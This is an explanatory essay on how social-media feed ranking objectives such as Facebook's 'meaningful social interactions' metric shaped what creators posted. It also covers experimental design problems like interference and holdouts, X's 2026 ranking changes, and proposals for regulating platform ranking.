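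BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the posts that still did well were divisive. One BuzzFeed list, which mocked things white people say, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough to count and were between strangers, they alone were worth 144,000 points. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip that also showed articles on divisive topics doing better.

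Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. A party in Poland estimated that the new formula had pushed its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness, so each report proves little by itself, but together they are more persuasive because parties in several countries described the same incentive.

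Facebook's staff identified the problem fairly quickly. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and then found the same pattern at thirteen other popular publishers. Data scientists later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this term for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content.

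Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg said he was open to testing it. But she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to improve people's lives, but within about two years it had become a launch metric that could block improvements.

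| When | What Facebook changed |
|---|---|
| By September 2018 | Added more recommended video in 11 countries, after finding that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India |
| Spring 2020 | Reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts |
| Autumn 2020 | Cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, having already lowered it from 5 to 1.5 |
| August 2021 | Expanded tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts |

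The company took about five months to respond to the loss of users in India, but about two years to make its first broad correction for false and divisive posts.

Even the weight of a single emoji raised a question of values. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reports that one employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another said that posts that cause anger might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Metz found that before staff chose a weight of either zero or 0.5 for the "angry" reaction, they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

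### Finding a signal for a value

Facebook wanted meaningful contact and used long comments as a proxy for it. Any new objective also needs a proxy, which may mean different things to different people. In Myanmar, for instance, people took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but as late as December 2019 Facebook gave it the same weight as any other reaction.

A platform can instead use a classifier, software that sorts posts into categories by their content. When a category is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are hostile, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 180 hostile posts and 490 harmless ones, so almost three-quarters of the flagged posts are harmless. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. If the people who labelled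 the training examples mistook a minority's slang for abuse, the classifier will make the same mistake, and that minority will lose more readers than anyone else.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, identify three properties that should affect how much a behaviour counts:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to do it with a post they value on reflection than with one they value less.
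- Noise is how much the predictions of the behaviour vary by chance, usually because the platform has little data on it.
- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for creators to inflate the behaviour artificially.

If creators do not respond to the weights, the best choice for users is:

weight of a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of its predictions

In a simple example, a platform can use predicted survey answers, predicted likes or both to decide which of two posts to show first. On average, the better post's predicted survey answer is 1 point higher than the other's, and its predicted like score is 0.5 points higher. But few people answer surveys, so the survey predictions have a standard deviation of 3 (a variance of 9), compared with 1 for the like predictions.

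| How the platform weights the two signals | Chance that the better post comes first |
|---|---|
| Survey answers only | 59% |
| Twice as much weight on survey answers, to match their value-faithfulness | 61% |
| Likes only | 64% |
| 4.5 times as much weight on likes, following the formula | 66% |

Survey answers reflect what users value twice as faithfully as likes do, but a platform that relied on surveys alone would still do worse than one that relied on likes alone. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to keep using engagement. Milli and colleagues note that Netflix came to rely more on viewing data than on ratings because viewing data were more plentiful.

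However, a company can reduce the noise by collecting more answers, so a platform that says its surveys are too noisy to use may not have spent enough on them. If the standard deviation of the survey predictions fell to 1, the formula would give survey answers twice the weight of likes, and the better post would come first 79 per cent of the time.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They used the "love" reaction as their measure of value and scored each of the other reactions by how closely it correlated with "love". They then ranked the most-viewed links of 2017. Their weights produced more value by this measure than weights that ignored noise, and more than Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The links their weights ranked highest also contained less misinformation and came from better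 sources, although the researchers had not aimed for either.

The result is encouraging but limited. "Love" is a questionable standard, since few people would choose it for a good report on a massacre. The researchers also re-ranked links that people had already shared, so publishers could not adjust to the new weights.

### Creators learn what the feed rewards

Once creators can respond to an objective, each has a reason to inflate the behaviours it rewards. In the model by Milli and colleagues, the effort a creator puts into inflating a behaviour is proportional to the behaviour's weight divided by how hard it is to inflate. Two creators compete for the top place, and inflation is equally hard for both, so they make the same effort and rank in the same order as they would have without it. Users lose nothing, but both creators waste their effort. To protect creators, a platform should put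 more weight on behaviours that are hard to fake.

That reassuring result for users depends on equal costs. A local newspaper that refuses to write misleading headlines will lose places in the feed to a site that writes them, and readers will see worse articles. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Before 2018, a long discussion under a political party's post may have been fair evidence that the post mattered to people. The same number of comments became weaker evidence once parties began writing posts to start arguments.

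Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on feeds has focused too much on whether ranking changes users' opinions. People who post also learn from ranking which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to read. A feed could therefore damage public debate even if an experiment found that it had persuaded nobody. The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks this feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

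Even a chronological feed does little to protect readers from the change in what people post. Someone who reads ten posts a week from the Polish party would have seen five negative ones before 2018 and eight afterwards, whatever the order. A new ranking rule has the same limitation at first, because it can choose only from what people have written. The party might return to positive posts once they did well again, but it would have to notice the change and trust it to last. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that years of shifting policies had already convinced them they could not rely on Facebook for traffic.

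Creators who do well under one objective also have a reason to defend it. In June 2018, senior Republicans met Facebook executives to complain about changes to the feed. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's 2016 digital campaign, saw the changes as a way to suppress conservative videos. Yet Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which Republican groups gained on Facebook from late 2018. The study could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. If the new formula did benefit those groups, they would have had as much reason to oppose removing it as introducing it.

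### What short experiments miss

Facebook tested MSI on some of its users three times before launching it, but those tests could hardly have shown how political parties would respond. If a test covers 1 per cent of users and halves how often they see angry posts, a party's angry post that used to get 10,000 views still gets 9,950, so the party has no reason to write differently. After a full launch, the same post gets 5,000 views, and the party may well reconsider.

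Users also affect one another, which can make a large effect look small in a test. Statisticians call this interference. If a new ranking leads people in the test group to write 10 per cent more comments, their friends in the comparison group will receive more comments and answer some of them. If those friends then write 4 per cent more comments, the test will show a difference of only about 6 per cent.

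*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) examines a slower kind of interference, in which each person's clicks and shares affect what the next person sees. In its model, an article's popularity is the number of clicks plus a weight, η, times the number of likes and shares. The model assumes that people with extreme views are more likely to like or share an article they agree with.

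Suppose a moderate article has 80 clicks and 4 shares, and an extreme one has 40 clicks and 20 shares. When η is 0, the moderate article leads by 80 to 40. When η is 5, the extreme article leads by 140 to 100. The extreme article then moves up the feed, where its higher position brings it more clicks and shares. This loop barely starts in a small trial, because almost all the clicks and shares come from people outside the trial.

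The harm depends on who shares the articles. If a tenth of each article's readers shared it regardless of their views, the moderate article would be twice as popular as the extreme one for any η. Germano and colleagues suggest that entertainment and other soft news may work this way. If so, a weight that distorts political news could be harmless for recipes.

In a 2025 working paper, Germano and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in survey data, using 26,558 interviews with Italian adults between June 2017 and June 2018. After Facebook's change, the share who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who relied on the internet to form political opinions than among people who did not; the overall average was 36 per cent. The difference became statistically significant only in the third month, long after an ordinary test would have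 ended. Results from American surveys were in the same direction.

The Italian surveys did not ask about Facebook. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and although the result holds without the interviews from before the election, online campaigning could have had lasting effects of its own. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that MSI made people more extreme, and stronger evidence that a test lasting a week or two is too short to show whether it did.

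Companies can detect slow effects with a holdout group, a random set of users whom they exempt from changes for a long period. Moehring and colleagues propose year-long comparisons of this kind. A holdout can reveal the combined effect of many changes whose individual effects are too small to detect. If a company launches fifty changes in a year and each lowers users' well-being by 0.005 standard deviations, it would need about 630,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect of any one change. If the effects add up, the holdout group will be better off by 0.25 standard deviations at the end of the year, which the company could detect with about 250 people in each group.

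A holdout would show whether the main feed gradually drives people away, or leaves them less satisfied or more anxious, but it would have missed most of what happened to politics on Facebook after 2018. People who kept the old formula would still have read the angrier posts that political parties were now writing, so comparing the two groups would have understated the new formula's effect.

A company could measure how creators respond by applying new weights to the posts of randomly chosen creators. But every place in the feed that those creators gain is one that others lose, and Milli and colleagues warn that such tests can interfere with the tests a company is running on users. The company could instead change the feed for a whole country and compare it with similar countries. Interference is then much smaller, but there are few countries to compare, and an election or a war in one of them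 can hide the effect of the new weights.

### What a change costs the company

Facebook's parent company had revenue of $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertising. If revenue were proportional to the time people spent on its platforms, a change that reduced that time by 0.5 per cent would cost about $430 million a year. The real connection is looser, but the figure helps explain why managers worry about losses that no user would notice. Less hostility between political parties might greatly benefit the public, but it brings the company little revenue.

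Engineers feel these pressures through their teams' goals. According to Moehring and colleagues, companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. A team that proposes a calmer feed may have the change rejected and also miss its target.

Managers who resist alternatives to engagement usually argue that the platform would lose users, and some good evidence supports them. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when researchers gave them chronological feeds.

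But Cunningham and colleagues also find that platforms can increase retention further by adding quality signals and survey answers about individual posts. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had mixed effects on use. Engagement did not change when Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, according to technology writer Ben Werdmuller's summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

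The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so removing "angry" changed few scores by much. The case shows that Facebook could make this repair easily, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to adopt a new objective.

The companies' claim is largely right about feeds with no ranking but wrong about alternatives in general, because a feed that combines engagement with other signals can keep more users than one that ranks by engagement alone. The trade-off may still become harder over time, because a company will readily adopt improvements that also raise usage, and the remaining proposals will tend to be those that reduce it. Facebook's two-year experiment with low-quality posts suggests that some of these proposals may appear to reduce usage only because the company tested them too briefly.

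### What X found easy to change

X made several changes to its ranking in 2026 without giving up engagement. In July it began to make posts more visible to mutual follows, people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, then head of product, called this a "small tweak" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). He said the algorithm had lacked data on mutual follows, so friends had appeared less often among the replies to people's posts, and the reply section had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers. *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow* (Moon, 2026) also presents the change mainly as a boost for friends' replies.

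In October Elon Musk, who controls X, described new models that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X had not said when the models would take effect or how much weight they would have relative to other signals.

These changes were easy because X already had the data and could see the results quickly. Nobody at X had to agree on what makes a post good for society. Finishing a long post is probably better evidence of interest than tapping on it, but people also finish posts that infuriate them.

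A penalty for posts written only to collect replies would be harder to get right. A baker may ask customers which loaf to bring back because she wants to know, while another account may ask the same question just to get replies. Software that analyses only the text can't distinguish the two, and if it penalised certain phrases, the second account would soon find new ones. X could check whether the author reads and answers the replies, but anyone can automate that.

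Ranking by approval across political divides is harder still. X began a pilot in 2025, but the main weights it published in August 2026 include no term for such approval, and the company has not said why. One likely difficulty is that X needs ratings from both sides before it can score a post, and most posts lose their audience within hours. Such a ranking would also have to pass tests of its effect on usage, where a boost for friends' posts has the advantage of giving people an immediate reason to reply.

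### What outsiders can test and require

Researchers can test some objectives without a platform's permission. They can reorder a volunteer's feed with a browser extension, as several experiments on hostility did, or compare surveys from before and after a change, as Germano and colleagues did. On Bluesky, they can also give volunteers a custom feed for weeks at a time. But they cannot change what everyone sees or find out which proposals a company tried and rejected.

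Working with the company solves some of these problems, but researchers then depend on it to tell them when the conditions of an experiment change. The report on the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, for example, did not account for emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed, which Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out.

Moehring and colleagues therefore want the law to require platforms to disclose their ranking weights, audited holdout results, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design their feeds. The metrics may be the most useful disclosure, because they show which weights a company is likely to adopt next, while the current weights show only what the feed rewards today. Outside the United States, the researchers would also require platforms to measure and publish the total harm their recommendations cause to groups at particular risk.

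Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, would go further and limit what companies may launch. They compare the present to nineteenth-century industrial cities, where governments had to build ways to measure disease before they could control it. They want product teams to measure public health as well as growth in their randomised tests. A company could pursue profit as it liked until a change meaningfully worsened one of the health measures. They would begin with mental health and social trust, because people with different politics already agree that these matter.

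This approach helpfully spares anyone outside the company from having to design the feed. But most changes have tiny effects, so a rule that blocked only changes with proven harm would let nearly all of them through. The rule would work better if it applied to a year's changes together, with a holdout group for comparison. Companies might also learn to improve the official measure without improving people's lives, for example by surveying users straight after showing them pleasant posts. An auditor could make this harder by choosing the timing and wording of the questions.

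Germano and colleagues instead propose taxing platforms a small amount for each like or share. Giving likes and shares a high weight would then be less profitable, so the company would lower it. The government would not have to judge whether any post was true. But a platform could respond by rewarding viewing time, which would escape the tax and might cause similar harm. The researchers also suggest taxing political posts more than entertainment, which fits their finding about soft news. Officials would then have to decide which posts are political, and a government could use that power to make criticism of itself more expensive for platforms to carry.

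### Changes that lasted

The most durable changes of objective have improved something the company already cared about. YouTube kept watch time as its objective despite the immediate drop in views, because its managers cared more about whether people came back. Misleading titles had also made clicks easy to win, so creators who made videos worth watching had reason to welcome the change. Facebook's MSI lasted for years because it raised the number of daily users and because its harms fell largely on people and institutions that the company's main metrics did not cover.

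Facebook's retreat from political posts was less durable. The company cut back on them in 2021 in response to user surveys and to criticism of how people had used the platform before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news then became less visible on Facebook, and noted that earlier research had not settled whether such changes affected mainly untrustworthy sources or all news pages. In January 2025, after another presidential election, Meta announced that it would show people more political content again. The policy had depended on public pressure, and when that pressure changed, the company had little commercial reason to keep it.
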